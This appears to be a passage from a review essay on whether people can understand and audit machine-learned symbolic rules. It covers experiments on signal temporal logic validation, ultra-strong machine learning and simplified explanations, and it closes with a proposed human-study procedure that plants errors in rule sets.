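- G[a, b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b.
- F[a, b] φ means that φ holds at one or more moments from a to b.

Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent. An engineer proposes the rule

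F[0, 30](at goal) ∧ G[0, 20](distance to opponent > 1)

This rule is invalid because it permits a losing route. Its second condition ends at step 20, so the robot may run into an opponent at step 25 and reach the goal at step 28. Many other routes that obey the rule win, so a reader who looks only for a winning route will miss the fault.

In the experiment, 62 adults judged rules like this for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Most came from the general public, and some were researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 pairs of a rule and a starting map. They could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because it permitted a plan that loses.

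The rules had 17 to 49 symbols and appeared in three formats: a formula, indented English text, and a decision tree. People tended to prefer the text, but format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

Participants scored 13.6 out of 30 on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers, but worse than the 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, because half of the rules were valid.

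People judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but they usually failed to spot rules that permitted a loss, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety review. Since they were right only 45% of the time overall, they must have judged fewer than about 40% of the invalid rules correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. They saw signs of the same bias towards approval when they reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of students and researchers who already knew a related logic.

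Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its correlation with score was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's rankings. The 13 people most familiar with the field were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly less confident when they were wrong.

### Making people show their work

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning would help. Each of 55 people judged ten rules, each 43 to 97 symbols long, as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw routes before answering. To answer "valid", they needed three routes that obeyed the rule and won, and to answer "invalid", they needed one that obeyed the rule and lost. For one of these groups, a program checked whether each route obeyed the rule.

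| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the differences between groups were not significant. Random guessing between two answers would score 50%. Always answering "valid" would score the percentage of rules that were valid, which is 50% only if the test was balanced.

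Most of the rise from 45% to 65% comes from having fewer answers to choose from. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the first experiment scored 0.18 and the second 0.30. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average.

The study found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out an effect of active learning. After exclusions, each group had only 13 to 15 people. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Active learning may help by a few points, but even the best group got a third of its answers wrong.

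The routes people drew may explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to follow. But when a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than people who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed it. Three routes can all obey a rule and win without showing that every permitted route wins. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

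### Learned rules that people could use

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie called a machine learner "strong" if it expresses what it has learned in symbols, and "ultra-strong" if it also teaches this to people, who then do better than they would by studying the training examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do science.

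Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They invented a chemistry problem with the same logical structure as "grandparent" and gave it to 43 students who knew Prolog. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they read four rules learned by a program called Metagol, their average rose to 5.24.

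Some of that gain could come from practice, since the same students took both tests. The second group is a cleaner comparison because its members took only one test, after seeing the rules. They averaged 4.33, still far above 1.76.

Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing on those alone would score 2.5 on average. The unaided students scored less than that, perhaps because many did not attempt an answer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer, but both groups that had seen the rules scored well above 2.5.

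An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that length alone is a poor measure of how hard such rules are to read. It tested 78 students on programs for family relations. Students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent", which took up to eight rules, but only about 4.2 on "ancestor", which took at most four, because the definition of "ancestor" refers to itself.

Familiar names such as "mother" also made programs easier to understand than labels such as "q2". In a hybrid system, however, a familiar name on a wrongly grounded concept will presumably make a false explanation easier to believe.

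### When an explanation does harm

The benefit of an explanation can be written as

E = average score with the explanation − average score without it

where different people, assigned at random, make up the two groups. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that E can be negative. They propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". It must be short enough for people to remember, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem unaided.

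They tested this idea with a game equivalent to noughts and crosses. A written rule for winning in one move should add nothing, because anyone can see the winning move. A rule for winning in two moves should help, but a rule for winning in three may have more parts than people can hold in mind, and they may then apply it wrongly. Participants whose explanations fell outside the window did significantly worse than people who learned without explanations.

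In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer, Muggleton and Schmid (2022) found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity.

Language models can turn rules into fluent prose, but fluency does not reliably predict whether people learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), 144 people learned to find a fault in a circuit by choosing the test that best splits the possible faults in half. One group learned from examples alone, another also read explanations that language models had written from learned logic programs, and a third read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the handwritten templates that had helped people in earlier studies.

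Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, the experts' explanations produced a large improvement on circuits, while the generated ones produced none. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, so it needs repeating. They suggest that the generated explanations were too long for the task, a flaw the judges did not penalize.

### Removing irrelevant detail

A program could shorten explanations that are too long. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways to do this. Suppose the rule is that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, "removal" drops that condition. "Clustering" replaces "water" and "mud" with the single condition "water or mud".

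The experiment had 99 participants and three topics: flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each topic, people studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without them. Compared with people who read the full explanations:

- those who read clustered explanations were more accurate
- those who read explanations with both changes were more accurate and also faster
- those who read explanations with removal alone showed no significant gain in accuracy or speed.

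The group with both changes was also faster than the group with clustering alone, so Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removal reduces effort and clustering improves understanding. But the removal-only group had only 15 people, and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant. Every group received some explanation, so the study compares kinds of explanation and does not measure the benefit of having one.

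Neither change significantly affected confidence. People were again better at confirming cases that belonged to the category (82% accuracy) than at rejecting those that did not (70%). This may not be the approval bias that Siu and colleagues found, because both examples people studied for each topic belonged to the category.

Removing conditions from a rule can mislead anyone auditing a system, because a condition that is irrelevant to the chosen cases may matter in others. For example, if none of the chosen scenes contains an emergency, a program may shorten "stop if there is a red light and no emergency" to "stop if there is a red light". The shorter rule explains all of those scenes correctly but gives the wrong prediction for an ambulance responding to an emergency.

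### Why the results differ

The rules in the successful experiments were not much shorter. Muggleton and colleagues count every predicate and variable, which gives 36 symbols for their four chemistry rules. That is within the range of 17 to 49 in Siu and colleagues' experiment, although the two counts are not exactly comparable. The number of symbols did not significantly predict accuracy in either STL study.

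Training explains some of the difference, because Muggleton and colleagues' students had all studied Prolog. But knowledge of formal methods helped only slightly with STL, and Saribatur and colleagues' participants did fairly well with English explanations, even without special training.

The best explanation is what people had to do:

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues | Apply rules to one new case at a time | 4.33 to 5.24 out of 7 |
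| Saribatur and colleagues | Classify one new case at a time | 82% on positive cases, 70% on negative |
| Siu and colleagues | Decide whether every permitted plan wins | 45%, with three answers |
| Hurley and colleagues | Decide whether every permitted route wins | 65%, with two answers |

Applying a rule to one case takes a few steps, but deciding whether every permitted route wins means searching for an exception. A robot that can move in four directions at each of 30 steps has more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences of moves. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students of Z, another formal language, whose results fit this pattern. The students were right 89% of the time when recognizing symbols, 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations.

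These experiments support using short rules to explain individual decisions to people who have learned to read such rules. They give little support to the idea that a person can approve a set of rules by reading it.

For large systems, the failures are more informative than the successes. The STL rules described a simple game in which the opponents stood still, and most real robots need more complicated rules. But professional reviewers would know their own system and have more time and more at stake. They could also use a solver to search for exceptions, if someone can state the goal formally. Human judgement is most needed for goals like "watch out for nearby cyclists", which, unlike "reach the flag", are not easy to state formally.

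People who inspect a hybrid system must also judge whether its concepts are right. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports experiments in which people could change a model's concepts and see how its prediction changed. Members of the public intervened more often when the model was inaccurate. Interventions became less frequent over time, perhaps because people had learned how the model behaved. But changing concepts to test a model takes effort, and the paper warns that it may not be practical or obvious for every user.

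### A test procedure

A team can test its own representation before claiming that people understand it. Suppose the intended rule for the dashcam car is

stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬officer waving))

and the team plants an error by moving a bracket:

stop ⇔ ((pedestrian ∨ red light) ∧ ¬officer waving)

The faulty car would drive on when an officer is waving and a pedestrian is in the way. The two rules agree in six of the eight possible scenes, so someone who confuses them would score 75% on a test that used each scene once. On ordinary street images, where waving officers are rare, that person would score nearly 100%.

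1. **Recruit and assign.** Recruit people like those who will use the system, and assign them at random to two groups. Both see the same example scenes and the car's actions, but only one sees the rules.
2. **Ask for predictions.** Show new scenes and ask what the car *will* do, not what it should do. Include scenes in which likely misreadings give different answers, and some in which the rule contradicts common sense. Otherwise people can answer from their knowledge of traffic without using the rule.
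3. **Plant errors.** Put an error in half of the rule sets. Ask the first group whether each rule set is sound, and ask the control group whether the car would ever act wrongly.
4. **Offer corrections.** Describe four possible changes in terms of what the car would do, so that both groups can choose, and run the chosen version on all eight scenes. Guessing gives 25%.
5. **Record confidence and time** for every answer.

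The number of people needed depends on how much scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation / d)²

Detecting a 10-point difference takes 36 people per group if the standard deviation is 15 points, as in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, and 64 per group if it is 20 points, as in Siu and colleagues' study.

The team should report separately how many faulty rule sets people caught and how many sound ones they wrongly rejected. If 95% of rule sets in practice are sound, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95% of the time but catch no errors.

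Confidence matters because a team may want to send doubtful cases to a second reviewer. Doing so could have helped in Saribatur and colleagues' study, where confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones. In Siu and colleagues' study, the difference was too small to be useful.

If people miss the planted errors, the team can change the task and retest with new participants. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several rules is valid, so that they can't just approve the one in front of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program generate edge cases that only narrowly obey a rule. A reviewer would see the car drive towards a pedestrian while an officer waves, and would only have to recognize that this is wrong.
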